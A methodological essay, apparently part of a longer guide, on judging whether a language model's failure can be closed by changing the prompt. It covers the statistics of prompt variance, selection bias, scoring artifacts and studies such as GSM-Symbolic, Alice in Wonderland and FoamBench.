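The standard deviation of success rates across prompts can be small even when one prompt closes the failure completely. Suppose that one of 50 prompts always works and the other 49 never do. The mean success rate is 2%, the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, and the standard deviation is 0.14. The standard deviation would be the same if half the prompts succeeded 36% of the time and the other half 64%, although no prompt would then be close to reliable. Adding more useless prompts to the push set lowers the standard deviation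 further, even though the good prompt works as well as before.

| | Failure A | Failure B | One perfect prompt in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean success rate | 30% | 3% | 2% |
| Between-prompt standard deviation | 0.26 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Range from worst to best | 60 points | 5 points | 100 points |
| Rate of the best prompt | 70% | 5% | 100% |

Adding useless prompts to the set does not shrink the range, which is the gap between the best and worst prompts. But the range depends on the two most extreme results, which are the most likely to be partly due to luck. If five prompts all have a true rate of 30% and each gets ten runs, the best and worst will differ by about 33 points on average. Even with 40 runs each, the average gap is about 17 points. With ten runs per prompt, a tester who applied the practitioner's guide's 20% threshold would usually conclude that there was room for improvement,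 even among equally good prompts.

A large range can also come entirely from prompts that make things worse. If the original prompt succeeds 60% of the time and a badly chosen role lowers this to 10%, the range is 50 points even though no prompt improved on the original. A measure of the upper tail, such as the 95th percentile (the success rate that only the best 5% of prompts exceed), avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how badly the worst prompts do. But if one prompt in 50 always succeeds and the other 49 always fail, the 95th percentile is still zero.

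A failure is closable if only one means reaches the threshold t, so the right measure is the true rate of the best prompt. The spread across prompts is unnecessary if a tester has found a prompt that works, and it reveals little if they haven't. However, the observed rate of the best prompt is too high on average.

### The luck of the best prompt

If 20 prompts all have a true success rate of 30% and each is run 50 times, the standard error of each measured rate is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the best prompt will appear to succeed about 42% of the time, 12 points above its true rate, by chance alone.

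Statisticians call this selection error the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for its average size. Let s be the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² the share of their variance that reflects true differences, and κ the expected maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are prompts. When the search uses fresh data, the best score exceeds the true one by

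(1 − h²) · s · κ.

For the 20 identical prompts, h² is zero and the formula gives the 12-point overstatement. For failure A, about 95% of the observed variance is real, s is 0.27 and κ for five prompts is 1.16, so the overstatement is under 2 points. The best push probably has a true rate near 68% instead of 70%. Selection error is therefore largest when the prompts barely differ.

Accepting improvements one by one has a similar effect. Suppose a prompt change truly lowers the score by 5 points, and the test has a standard error of 5 points. The change will appear to help about one time in six, and a tester who keeps apparent improvements will then keep it. By the paper's calculation for such a case, the accepted change looks about 2.6 points better than the original prompt on average, so its measured effect is about 7.6 points too high. After dozens of such tests, the prompt may be worse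 than the original even though its recorded score is higher.

The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of results and measure its score on another. According to *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026), this separation stops the tester's choice from inflating the score. Its usual purpose in machine learning is to stop the model from memorising answers, which doesn't apply here because prompting does not train the model.

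Calculation cannot replace the fresh data. *Holdout Best-of-N* (Shah and Li, 2026) considers candidates that each have K independent scores, and a rule that selects the winner using J scores per candidate. It proves that an estimate of the winner's expected score that is unbiased for every score distribution exists only if J is smaller than K. If the selection uses all K scores, one fresh score of the winner is enough to remove the bias. The estimate from that one score would still be imprecise, because a single run can only score 0 or 1. If the fourth push on failure A succeeded in 66 of 100 fresh runs, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate would extend from about 57% to 75%.

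Running the chosen prompt again on the same items removes the luck of sampling, but the prompt may still suit those particular items, so a claim about a whole kind of task also requires new items. Wang makes an exception for cases where someone cares about one specific problem, such as an open question in mathematics. The AES attack is such a case, since there was only one cipher to attack. A tester also has to leave the new items alone until the end, because checking the score on them and then changing the prompt makes them part of the search.

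Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, turn this principle into a procedure called SIREN. After the search for prompts ends, the tester freezes a shortlist and takes a separate pool of items. SIREN splits this pool in two many times. In each split, one part sets each prompt's weight and the other supplies the scores, and SIREN averages the results over all the splits. Their experiments on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, showed that reporting the winning prompt's score from the search could be too optimistic and could change which system was chosen.

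SIREN needs an adjustment before it can measure whether a failure can be closed. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues weight the shortlisted prompts so evenly that one scoring 70% gets only about 1.8 times the weight of one scoring 10%. Applied to the observed rates of failure A, this weighting gives about 36%, far below the rate of the best push. They also describe a setting that puts more weight on the best prompt. To find out whether any push works, a tester would need to use that setting or simply pick the best prompt and run a fresh test on it.

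### How much of the variance comes from prompts?

Published shares range from under 1% to about half, mostly because the studies vary different things and divide by different totals.

Romanou and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and several sizes of Llama and Qwen, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They altered the questions in 15 ways meant to leave the correct answer unchanged. Most were disturbances such as typos, extra spaces and rows of quotation marks, but others paraphrased the question, gave the model a role or added an emotional appeal. A language model checked 2,400 of the riskiest alterations and flagged only five for losing information needed for the answer. Prompt changes accounted for roughly half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models, and for more than about 25% for the two commercial ones.

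These shares are upper limits because each combination of item and prompt got one run, so the prompt share includes any run-to-run noise, as Romanou and colleagues point out. It also includes the interaction between item and prompt. For Llama 3.3 70B, the average accuracy over the six benchmarks was 66.4% with the original questions and between 58.9% and 66.7% with the altered ones. Those 16 averages have a variance of about 0.0007, which is 0.3% of the total variance of 0.23 implied by their mean. Averaging over benchmarks hides some of the prompt effect, but most of the large share must come from individual answers that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, though hardly any of the alterations raised the model's average score.

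Messing reports a much smaller share for MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Four prompt variants gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, and the three terms involving prompts made up 2.7% of the variance. But his percentage refers to the uncertainty of the average score, not to the variance of single answers. Leaving out the terms for models and temperature, the variance of an average over N items, V prompts and R runs is

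σ²(item)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(interaction)/(N·V) + σ²(run)/(N·V·R).

With many items, the interaction and the noise almost disappear from this sum, although they may be large for any one item. The formula also explains Messing's advice to add items before prompts when working with a limited budget. On MMLU, running everything three times made the estimated average 1.6 to 2.4 times less accurate than following that advice. For diagnosing a single failure, however, repeated runs matter most, because the number of runs per prompt determines whether a prompt effect is visible.

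Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, did repeat their runs. They asked 12 models to think of uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 prompts and 100 runs for each combination of model and prompt. Five of the prompts used a deliberate strategy, such as an example, a creative persona or step-by-step reasoning, and four made small changes in wording, format, order or spelling. A program rated the originality of each idea, and the number of valid ideas served as a measure of fluency. The statistical model was

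score = overall mean + model effect + prompt effect + interaction of model and prompt + run-to-run noise.

The model accounted for 41% of the variance in originality, the prompt for 36%, their interaction for 12% and noise for 11%. For fluency, the model accounted for 51%, the prompt for 4%, the interaction for 11% and noise for 34%.

The variance test is run on one model at a time, so differences between models are irrelevant to it. If we exclude these differences and count the interaction between model and prompt as part of the prompt effect, prompts account for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% in fluency (the number of ideas). The prompts evidently had a strong effect on originality. Their weak effect on fluency is not evidence of a limit, because none of them was designed to change the number of ideas. The study also used only one object, so it cannot show whether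 a prompt that works for bottles also works for bricks.

Rewording alone usually has less effect. Kunievsky and Evans (2025), in *Measuring (a Sufficient) World Model in LLMs*, gave five Llama and Gemma models 15 everyday estimation tasks, such as how much tax someone owes or how many trucks a move requires. For each task, they set a key quantity, such as the person's income, to three different values. They also produced 50 wordings by translating the question into other languages and back, and collected 50 answers to each version. They divided the variance of the numerical answers into parts due to the key quantity, the wording and the model's own variability.

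In 65 of the 75 combinations of model and task, the wording accounted for less than 10% of the variance. The smallest share was 0.3%, for Llama 3.3 70B on the tax question, and the largest was 38%, for Gemma 3 27B on the length of a journey to Sydney. The model's own variability was the largest source of variance in 66 combinations. With 50 answers per wording, chance can add about two percentage points to the wording's share unless the calculation subtracts it, so some of the smallest shares may be partly noise.

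Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the Sydney question show why each wording should be run more than once. Wording accounted for 6% of the variance and the model's own variability for 94%. With a single answer per wording, the variance between wordings would have appeared to be about 17 times its real size. However, this method measures only how consistent the answers are, so a model that gave the same wrong answer to all 50 wordings would score perfectly. A small wording share also shows only that rewording makes little difference. It doesn't show what worked examples or a better method would do.

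### Estimating the effect of many prompts cheaply

Testing 100 prompts on every item of a benchmark costs 100 times as much as testing one. In 2024, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method called PromptEval that tests a small sample of the combinations and estimates the rest. It adapts a model that psychologists use for exams, with prompts in the place of students. Each prompt i has a quality θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

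1/(1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ))).

The method first spreads the available runs evenly over prompts and questions. It then fits the qualities and difficulties to the results, and uses the fitted model to predict the results of untested combinations. More advanced versions also use features of the prompt's text, so that results from one prompt help estimate the scores of similar ones. This gives an estimated score for every prompt, from which a tester can read off the median, the worst 5% or the best 5%. Maia Polo and colleagues interpret the 95th percentile as what an expert at writing prompts could achieve.

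The estimates were checked against full results for at least 100 prompts on each of three benchmarks. Accurate estimates typically took as many answers as two to four ordinary evaluations, though 200 answers were often enough for the median. The extremes usually needed more, which is a drawback for the variance test because it depends on whether a few top prompts do much better than the rest.

The formula also assumes that a better prompt improves the model's chances on every question. It has no term for a prompt that helps on some questions and hurts on others, so PromptEval would miss the hidden effect in the invented example above, where the two prompts had the same average. PromptEval also estimates scores only for prompts on a list fixed in advance. Zhang and colleagues treat estimating those scores as a different problem from scoring a prompt found by searching, so a prompt that PromptEval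 picks out still needs a fresh test.

Maia Polo and colleagues also ran 15 open models on MMLU with 100 prompt templates. Averaged over all subjects, the differences between templates were fairly small. Within single subjects, the best and worst templates typically differed by around 10 points, and for most models the templates that did best in one subject were not consistently best in others. Some of that gap comes from picking the highest and lowest of 100 noisy scores. A subject has about 250 questions on average, and if switching between any two templates changed whether the model was right on a tenth of them, purely by chance, the best and worst of 100 equally good templates would still differ by about 7 points.

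## Does a large swing show that the ability was already there?

A swing larger than chance would produce shows that the prompt affects the score. To conclude that the model could already do the task, a tester needs two more assumptions, either of which can be false. The first is that the score measures success at the task. The second is that success with one prompt comes from an ability that the other prompts failed to bring out.

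### Swings that come from the scoring

Benchmark software often marks answers by simple rules. On multiple-choice questions, it may compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, without letting the model write an answer. On open questions, it may search for a number after a fixed phrase, or count the words an answer shares with a reference answer. If a new prompt changes how the model phrases a correct answer, the rule may mark it wrong.

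To find out how much prompt sensitivity comes from such rules, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates differed in their wording, in whether they labelled the options with letters or numbers, and in how they asked for the answer. Hua and colleagues scored the responses by the usual rules where these existed. They also gave another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the question, the correct answer and each response, and asked whether the response matched the correct answer.

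The largest contrast came from Gemma-2 9B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under likelihood scoring, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Under the model judge, its accuracy averaged 90%, with a standard deviation of half a point. A tester who relied on the likelihood scores would have concluded from the 65-point swing that the better templates had uncovered an ability. Gemma could answer the questions, but there was no failure to close, because it answered them about equally well with every template.

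Rules can work if they are thorough enough. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the software simplified expressions and checked whether they were equivalent, and its scores were about as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark 600 responses per benchmark, covering 50 questions with all 12 templates, and these people largely agreed with the model judge. On 73% of the questions, all 12 templates led to the same verdict. On the other 27%, at least one template changed the verdict, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, that share was 48%. These shares include questions where only one template of the 12 deviated, so any single template may rarely matter. Still, the finding that prompts hardly matter applies to average scores, and the study tested only rewordings, not worked examples or other kinds of added help.

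### Guessing and lenient judges

Guessing can produce a swing even when the scoring software reads every answer correctly. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *a* of four-option questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its expected score is

a + (1 − a)/4,

so a model that knows nothing scores 25%. If a cautious prompt leads this model to reply "I am not sure" to 80% of the questions, its score falls to 5%. A push that demands an answer every time then adds 20 points without revealing any knowledge. When the model always answers, a tester can solve the formula for *a*, which gives (4 × score − 1)/3, or zero at a score of 25%.

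On a single four-option question, changing the prompt can raise the success rate from 0% to 100% even if the model doesn't know the answer. The model might always pick the first option under one prompt and the third under another, and the third might happen to be correct. Repeating the runs would give the same result. Shuffling the options between runs prevents this, because a model that always picks the same position will then be right about a quarter of the time, whichever position it picks.

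Model judges avoid the rigidity of fixed rules but may accept wrong answers. Let p be the true success rate, s the share of right answers that the judge accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The measured rate is

s·p + f·(1 − p).

If a judge accepts right answers at rate s and wrong answers at rate f for every prompt, it multiplies any difference between prompts by s − f. A uniformly lenient judge therefore makes prompts look more alike than they are. A judge creates a false swing only if its leniency varies with the prompt. Suppose two prompts both have a true success rate of 10%, and the judge accepts every right answer. If it also accepts 5% of short wrong answers and 30% of long, confident ones, a prompt that produces short answers will score 14.5% and one that produces long, confident answers will score 37%.

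The judge in Hua and colleagues' study was given the correct answer, which makes such errors less likely. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same averages on ARC-Challenge. Two judges can share a weakness, so the human marking is the better safeguard. A tester can do the same on a small scale by hand-marking a sample of answers from the best and worst prompts, without knowing which prompt produced each.

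### GSM-Symbolic and the argument from brittleness

Some researchers conclude from a genuine swing that the model lacks the ability. They argue that someone who can solve a problem should still solve it after an irrelevant change, such as a new name for a person in the story. If success depends on such details, they reason, something other than the ability produced it. The two best-known studies presenting this argument, both from 2024, mainly varied the question, whereas the variance test varies the prompt around it.

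Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates with replaceable names and numbers. They generated 50 versions of each question, making 50 test sets of 100 questions that required the same steps. They tested 25 models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. Gemma-2 9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 percentage points, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names, and adding conditions to the questions lowered them even more. Most models also scored higher on the original questions than on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that some of the originals had been in the training data, and hypothesised that models imitate reasoning steps seen in training without genuine logical reasoning.

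The gaps between sets are weak evidence for this. If a model had an 80% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone would put about 18 points between its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 questions, and somewhat less if some questions were much easier than others. Mirzadeh and colleagues could answer that a pupil who understood a problem would solve every version of it, so an 80% chance is itself the weakness. But the evidence for that weakness is the average score and the pattern of errors within each template, and the gap between sets adds little to it.

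A second test, GSM-NoOp, added a remark that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five. Scores fell for every model tested, by more than 65% for Phi-3-mini and significantly even for o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. Showing eight solved versions of the same problem without the remark did not restore the scores of the main models tested, though it helped some weaker ones considerably. Every number in a school problem usually matters, so the remark is arguably misleading and not just irrelevant. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may be good at arithmetic but bad at interpreting the question.

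The main comparison has since met a more detailed reply. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated it on 20 of the open models. Versions of the same question are not independent tests, so their statistical model gives each template its own difficulty:

log-odds of a correct answer = template difficulty + v·(1 for a new version, 0 for the original) + g·(size of the numbers).

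Without the last term, the effect v of being a new version was statistically significant for only eight of the 20 models, even with no correction for the number of models tested. Długosz and colleagues then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding their base-10 logarithms. A question containing 44 and 58 gets 3.4, and one containing 440 and 580 gets 5.4. The new versions tended to contain larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. When this term was included, v was no longer significant for four of the eight models. In those cases, the supposedly irrelevant change may simply have made the arithmetic harder.

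Długosz and colleagues also changed the format of the worked examples for the eight models, and the results suggest different causes. Gemma 2B's drop remained when the examples were reworded but was no longer significant when the examples listed the known quantities first, which may have helped the model keep track of them. Phi-2's drop was no longer significant when the model wrote a program instead of calculating the answer itself, which suggests trouble with arithmetic. Llama 3 8B did much worse with the reworded examples and often returned nothing. For Gemma-2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation the researchers found was patterns learnt from the training data.

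Their result doesn't show that the other 12 models had no drop. Each model answered only 100 original questions, so the test could easily miss a drop of a few points. All the models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent. But GPT-4o, the strongest conventional model in the original study, had shown only a negligible drop, so the case for brittleness in strong models already needed other evidence.

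### The "Alice in Wonderland" problem

That evidence came from a much simpler test, which states how many brothers and sisters Alice has and asks how many sisters her brother has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, for Alice herself. *Alice in Wonderland* (2024) reported a "dramatic breakdown" of basic reasoning on this problem in all the leading models of the time. A later version, *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026), gives fuller results.

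Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions with different small numbers. They combined each with three kinds of prompt (a plain one, one asking for careful thought, and one allowing only the final answer) and ran each combination at least 30 times. With all three kinds of prompt, GPT-4 was right almost every time when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and almost never when she had four sisters and one brother. With the two prompts that allowed reasoning, the averages over the four versions were 59% for GPT-4o, 51% for Claude 3 Opus and 48% for GPT-4. Most other models stayed well below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer.

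The control questions are the strongest part of the design. They describe the same kind of family but ask how many siblings Alice has, how many brothers her sister has, or how many girls there are in total. The last of these has the same answer as the original problem. Models that had failed almost completely on the original did well on the controls, so their failures were not caused by an inability to read the numbers, add them or follow family relations. However, the versions of the original differ in order as well as numbers, since two mention the brothers first and two mention the sisters first. A person would ignore the order, but finding the cause of GPT-4's swing would require varying the order and the numbers separately.

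Some weaker models also reached the right number by luck, through several mistakes that cancelled out, and Nezhurina and colleagues inspected responses by hand to correct for this. On the harder versions, most responses left out Alice and gave only the number of her sisters, so taking the most common answer from many runs would not have helped.

GPT-4's results are awkward for the variance test. A tester who tried the three prompts on the version with four sisters would have found success rates near zero each time and inferred a limit on the model's ability. On the version with four brothers, they would have found no failure. Neither result alone would have shown that GPT-4 could handle some versions of the problem and not others.

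Later models did better, though some of the gains may come from training on the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out a month after the problem was released and solved it in nearly every run, including when Bob replaced Alice. But it did badly on an unpublished version with both Alice and Bob. Nezhurina and colleagues deliberately reproduced this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem. Its scores rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still failed on the version with both Alice and Bob.

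They therefore used three less exposed problems to test reasoning models. On average across these problems, the largest conventional models scored well below 20%, most of the larger reasoning models scored 30% to 60%, and o1-preview and o3-mini exceeded 70%. DeepSeek-R1's scores still varied widely between versions that differed only in small details. Even o1-preview, which was nearly perfect on one of the three problems, ranged from below 60% to above 80% across versions of another. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026. Repeating the test would require new problems, since the published ones may now be in the training data.

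### Telling a hidden ability from a brittle one

The two readings are closer than they appear. Nezhurina and colleagues found fully correct reasoning in some responses from large models, and conclude that the ability is "fragile and cannot be accessed robustly". Someone who attributes failures to defaults could accept that description. The readings differ on whether success under some conditions is enough to say that a model can do the task. A tester can leave that question open and ask only whether the failure can be closed, which three observations help to decide.

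What a large swing shows depends partly on whether the change that raised the score was helpful or irrelevant. If asking the model to list the known quantities raises the score, the request plausibly removed an obstacle, so the tester can expect it to help again. If an extra space raises the score, the tester has no such reason to expect further gains, and another extra space may undo the first one. An irrelevant change can still turn out to work reliably, but the tester can learn this only from measurements.

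The most informative test is whether a single prompt works on new items. Suppose ten rewordings each reliably solve a random 20% of items, regardless of which items the others solve. At least one rewording will then solve about 89% of items, and for most items the swing will be real and repeatable. Yet each rewording still solves only 20% of new items, and nobody can tell in advance which one to use. In the variance split, this is pure interaction between item and prompt. A change that removes an obstacle common to many items raises the average, and can take success on new items from 20% to 70%. A set of rewordings can still be useful if someone can recognise a correct answer, because the rewordings then serve as repeated attempts.

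How far the gain persists also matters, and a tester can check this by rerunning the winning prompt, rewording it slightly, and changing the names and numbers in the items. Some of the new items should look different on the surface but keep the same structure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, passed when Bob replaced Alice, and only the version with both of them exposed its weakness. If the gain appears only on near copies of the original items, the tester has closed a narrow failure and should describe it that way.

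| Pattern | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The swing disappears when people mark the answers | Scoring error, with no change in the model's success |
| The score rises only to the level of random guessing | No sign of the ability |
| Irrelevant changes decide which items succeed, and no prompt does well on fresh items | Brittle success, not a closable failure for this kind of item |
| One push reaches the required rate on fresh items and survives rewording | Closable, and probably an existing ability if the push gave little help |
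| The gain holds for near copies but not for problems with the same structure | Closable only for a narrow kind of item |

### What happens inside the model

Behaviour alone cannot show whether a model that failed a task had a working mechanism that the prompt failed to activate. Yang, Li and colleagues looked for such mechanisms in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (ICML, 2026). They compared prompts that describe a task in words with prompts that show examples of it. On some tasks, the choice of prompt made a large difference. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at naming the opposites of a fixed set of words varied by a factor of four.

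They mainly studied attention heads, the many small units in each layer of the network that gather information from earlier tokens. Researchers can translate a head's output into the words it makes more likely. For a prompt about the capital of Japan, some heads' outputs translated to words such as "cities", which describe the task rather than the answer. Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. Across 17 simple tasks, the two styles of prompt shared 73% of these heads on average. The task heads appear to steer other heads, which retrieve the answer itself, such as "Tokyo".

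To test whether the task heads affect the answer, Yang and colleagues recorded the heads' average output on prompts that stated the task, then inserted that output while the model read a bare prompt such as "Japan:". Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the recording came from instructions or examples. A recording from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have this effect.

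The same heads help explain failures. They activated less strongly on prompts that led to wrong answers, and boosting their output corrected some of those answers. In other failures, the model did a different task from the intended one. One prompt paired Siri with Apple, and the missile Hwasong-6 with North Korea, then asked about the Bluesmobile, a car from a film. The intended answer was its maker, Dodge, but the missile example could also be read as "name the country", and the model answered "America".

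For tasks of this kind, the experiment is good evidence of a hidden ability. The inserted signal was an average over many prompts, so it identified the task without supplying the answer, which the model must already have been able to retrieve. The experiment also counts against the idea that each wording triggers a separate memorised response.

The evidence comes mostly from tasks that need a single fact or a simple change to a word, and that can be named in a word or two. Even there, the task heads accounted for as little as 10% of performance on some tasks and as much as 90% on others, and many failed prompts kept failing. Yang and colleagues found effects of 12% to 50% on tasks that join two facts. They could also switch a model from JavaScript to Python, which shows control over the choice of language but not over whether the program works. These experiments don't test long chains of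 reasoning, such as solving the Tower of Hanoi, where the model may know exactly what the task is and still make mistakes.

Other work on internals gives a less orderly picture. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's score for the correct answer into contributions from combinations of words. With v for the score when only the listed words are visible, the contribution of the pair "green" and "hand" is

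v(green, hand) − v(green) − v(hand) + v(neither).

In the example cases, trivial changes to the prompt, such as replacing "Answers" with "ANSWERS", made 60% to 80% of the important contributions change sign, more than double or more than halve, even though the model's answer stayed the same. This suggests that a model's processing can be unstable even when its answer is stable. But one can split any function into such contributions, so they need not correspond to steps in the network. The contribution of four words also combines 16 separate scores, and if each score shifts slightly and independently, the total shifts about four times as much as a single score. Some of the instability may therefore come from the method. Across 50 open models, Qin and colleagues found less instability in larger models, in those trained to follow instructions, and in prompts with worked examples.

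Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, studied the internal states that a model computes for prompts with the same meaning. If h₀ and h₁ are the states for two such prompts, and g measures how steeply the log-probability of the correct answer changes with the state, then approximately

difference in log-probability ≤ |g| × |h₁ − h₀|.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the states moved apart from layer to layer, although extracting the shared meaning might be expected to bring them together. Forcing them to be equal at one layer reduced the difference between the outputs, which is unsurprising because the later layers then start from almost the same information. The bound is only an upper limit on the difference, so a model whose states are far apart may still give the same answer.

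These results are compatible with the shared task heads, because a few components can carry the same signal while much of the rest of the network responds to the wording. None of the three studies shows how to confirm that a model has an ability that no prompt has yet brought out. Yang and colleagues used prompts that led to correct answers both to identify their task heads and to get the signal for their repairs, so if every prompt fails, there is no successful run to copy the signal from.

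## What follows when no prompt helps?

A flat result directly shows only that the prompts in the push set fail. A closable failure also gives a flat result if the push set contains no prompt that works. The result is therefore good evidence that the failure is fixed only to the extent that the push set was likely to include a working prompt if one existed.

### What zero successes can rule out

Imagine that a tester draws prompts independently from some population, such as all the prompts that a certain optimiser might write, and that a share q of them works. The chance that n draws contain no working prompt is (1 − q)ⁿ. If 20 draws all fail, the 95% upper bound on q is the value that makes this chance 5%:

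(1 − q)²⁰ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

If 20 randomly drawn prompts of one kind all fail, up to about 14% of prompts of that kind could still work. If only 1 prompt in 100 works, a tester who draws 20 has an 82% chance of finding none that work, and needs to draw about 300 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

Real push sets usually rule out less than this, because prompts by one person are not independent. Someone who writes 20 prompts may have only five ideas, each worded four ways. If all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together, there are only five independent draws, and the upper bound rises from 14% to 45%. The bound also does not cover prompts that the writer would never think of. If the working prompt relies on a method they have never heard of, writing more prompts will not help.

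Using software to write the prompts doesn't remove the problem. Gong and Wen concluded that optimised prompts fail systematically, depending on how well the type of edit suits the type of task. Twenty prompts from one optimiser may therefore all have the same fault.

A working prompt can also fail by chance. If it succeeds with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing at least one success in k runs is

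1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Five runs of a prompt that works half the time give a 97% chance of at least one success. If the prompt works only 5% of the time, ten runs give a 40% chance, and it takes 59 runs to reach 95%.

Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, measured how much a few runs can miss, though they were looking for unsafe answers rather than successes. They gave 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. In five runs each, 4,923 of the prompts produced no unsafe answer, but 790 of these (16%) produced at least one in a separate set of 150 runs. The overall share of unsafe answers hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. Five runs per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the average well, but they often missed that a particular prompt could produce a rare unsafe answer. Some of the 790 may be labelling errors, since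 the automated judge agreed with a human marker on only 80% of 200 responses and had many chances over 150 runs to flag a safe answer by mistake.

With a budget of 100 runs, a tester has to choose between trying more prompts and repeating each one. If one prompt in ten works, and a working prompt succeeds on 20% of its runs, the chance of seeing any success is:

- 41% with five prompts and 20 runs each;
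- 75% with 20 prompts and five runs each;
- 87% with 100 prompts and one run each.

Trying varied prompts is better for finding a first success, provided the prompts really differ. The successful prompt then needs a fresh test, as any chosen prompt does.

### How far a flat result should change the odds

Bayes' rule turns these considerations into a probability that the failure is closable. Let d be the detection rate, meaning the share of closable failures that the push set reveals. Assume also that the test leaves 95% of fixed failures unmoved, and that the other 5% only seem to move, because of scoring errors, guessing or chance. Then

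odds of "closable" after a flat result = odds before × (1 − d)/0.95.

If the odds were even before the test and the push set detects 90% of closable failures, the chance that the failure is closable falls from 50% to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.95), or about 10%, when no prompt helps. If the push set detects only half of them, the chance is still about 34%. The table adds a weaker push set and two other starting probabilities.

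| Detection rate of the push set | 20% likely to be closable before the test | 50% likely before | 80% likely before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% after a flat result | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 12% | 34% | 68% |
| 20% | 17% | 46% | 77% |

The bottom row is close to the earlier case in which one prompt in 100 works and the tester draws 20, for a detection rate of 18%. At that rate, a flat result hardly changes the odds. A large swing is much more informative under the same assumptions. Starting from even odds, with a detection rate of 50%, it raises the chance that the failure is closable to 91%.

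A second push set helps if it differs enough from the first. Suppose it also detects half of the closable failures, and its misses are unrelated to the first set's. If no prompt in the second set helps either, the chance that the failure is closable falls from 34% to 22%. Twenty more prompts in the same style as the first set would lower it much less.

The weakest part of the calculation is the detection rate, d, which nobody has measured for ordinary failures. Measuring it would require a collection of failures already known to be closable or not, and researchers have come closest to one by training models to hide an ability. The detection rate also depends on which methods of closing a failure the definition of "closable" includes. A push set made up only of prompts may detect nearly every failure that a prompt can close, but still miss most of those that need a tool or a reference document.

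### FoamBench: flat for prompts, but not for other means

*CFDLLMBench* (Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can set up fluid-flow simulations in OpenFOAM, a free program that engineers use. Each simulation typically needs six or seven configuration files with 300 to 600 lines in total. The hardest part, FoamBench Advanced, has 16 cases that experts designed not to resemble the program's tutorials. A model succeeds if the simulation runs and its result is close enough to a reference solution.

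With a plain prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 0.7% of the time. Somasekharan and colleagues refined the human-written prompts with the help of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and tested five variants, the best of which reached 1.2%. One success in a single pass through 16 cases would be 6.25%, so both figures are presumably averages over several passes, and the difference between them may be only a success or two. By the variance test, this failure looks like one that can't be closed by changing the prompt.

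The scaffold Foam-Agent raised the rate to 25%, or four cases out of 16. It gives the model files from similar simulations as examples, and a reviewing step reads the error messages and has the model try again. With only one of these aids, the model solved two cases. The 95% confidence interval for four out of 16 is wide, from 7% to 52%, but even its lower end is well above what the prompts achieved. A second scaffold built on the same two ideas solved two cases with both aids, three with only the reviewer and none with only retrieval. The evidence for the reviewing step is therefore more consistent.

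The flat result was accurate for those five prompts but is weak evidence about others. Even five independent failures are consistent with up to 45% of such prompts working, and these five had a common origin. Somasekharan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study prompts extensively. The result was also a poor predictor of what methods other than prompting could do.

However, the improvement doesn't show that Claude could already do the task on its own. According to an analysis of the errors, retrieval mostly prevented missing or undefined settings, while the reviewer mostly caught files that contradicted each other. Retrieval supplied knowledge, and the reviewer gave the model feedback and more attempts. Foam-Agent also cost an average of $6.56 per case, which a small budget might not cover.

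### When the verdict depends on the optimiser

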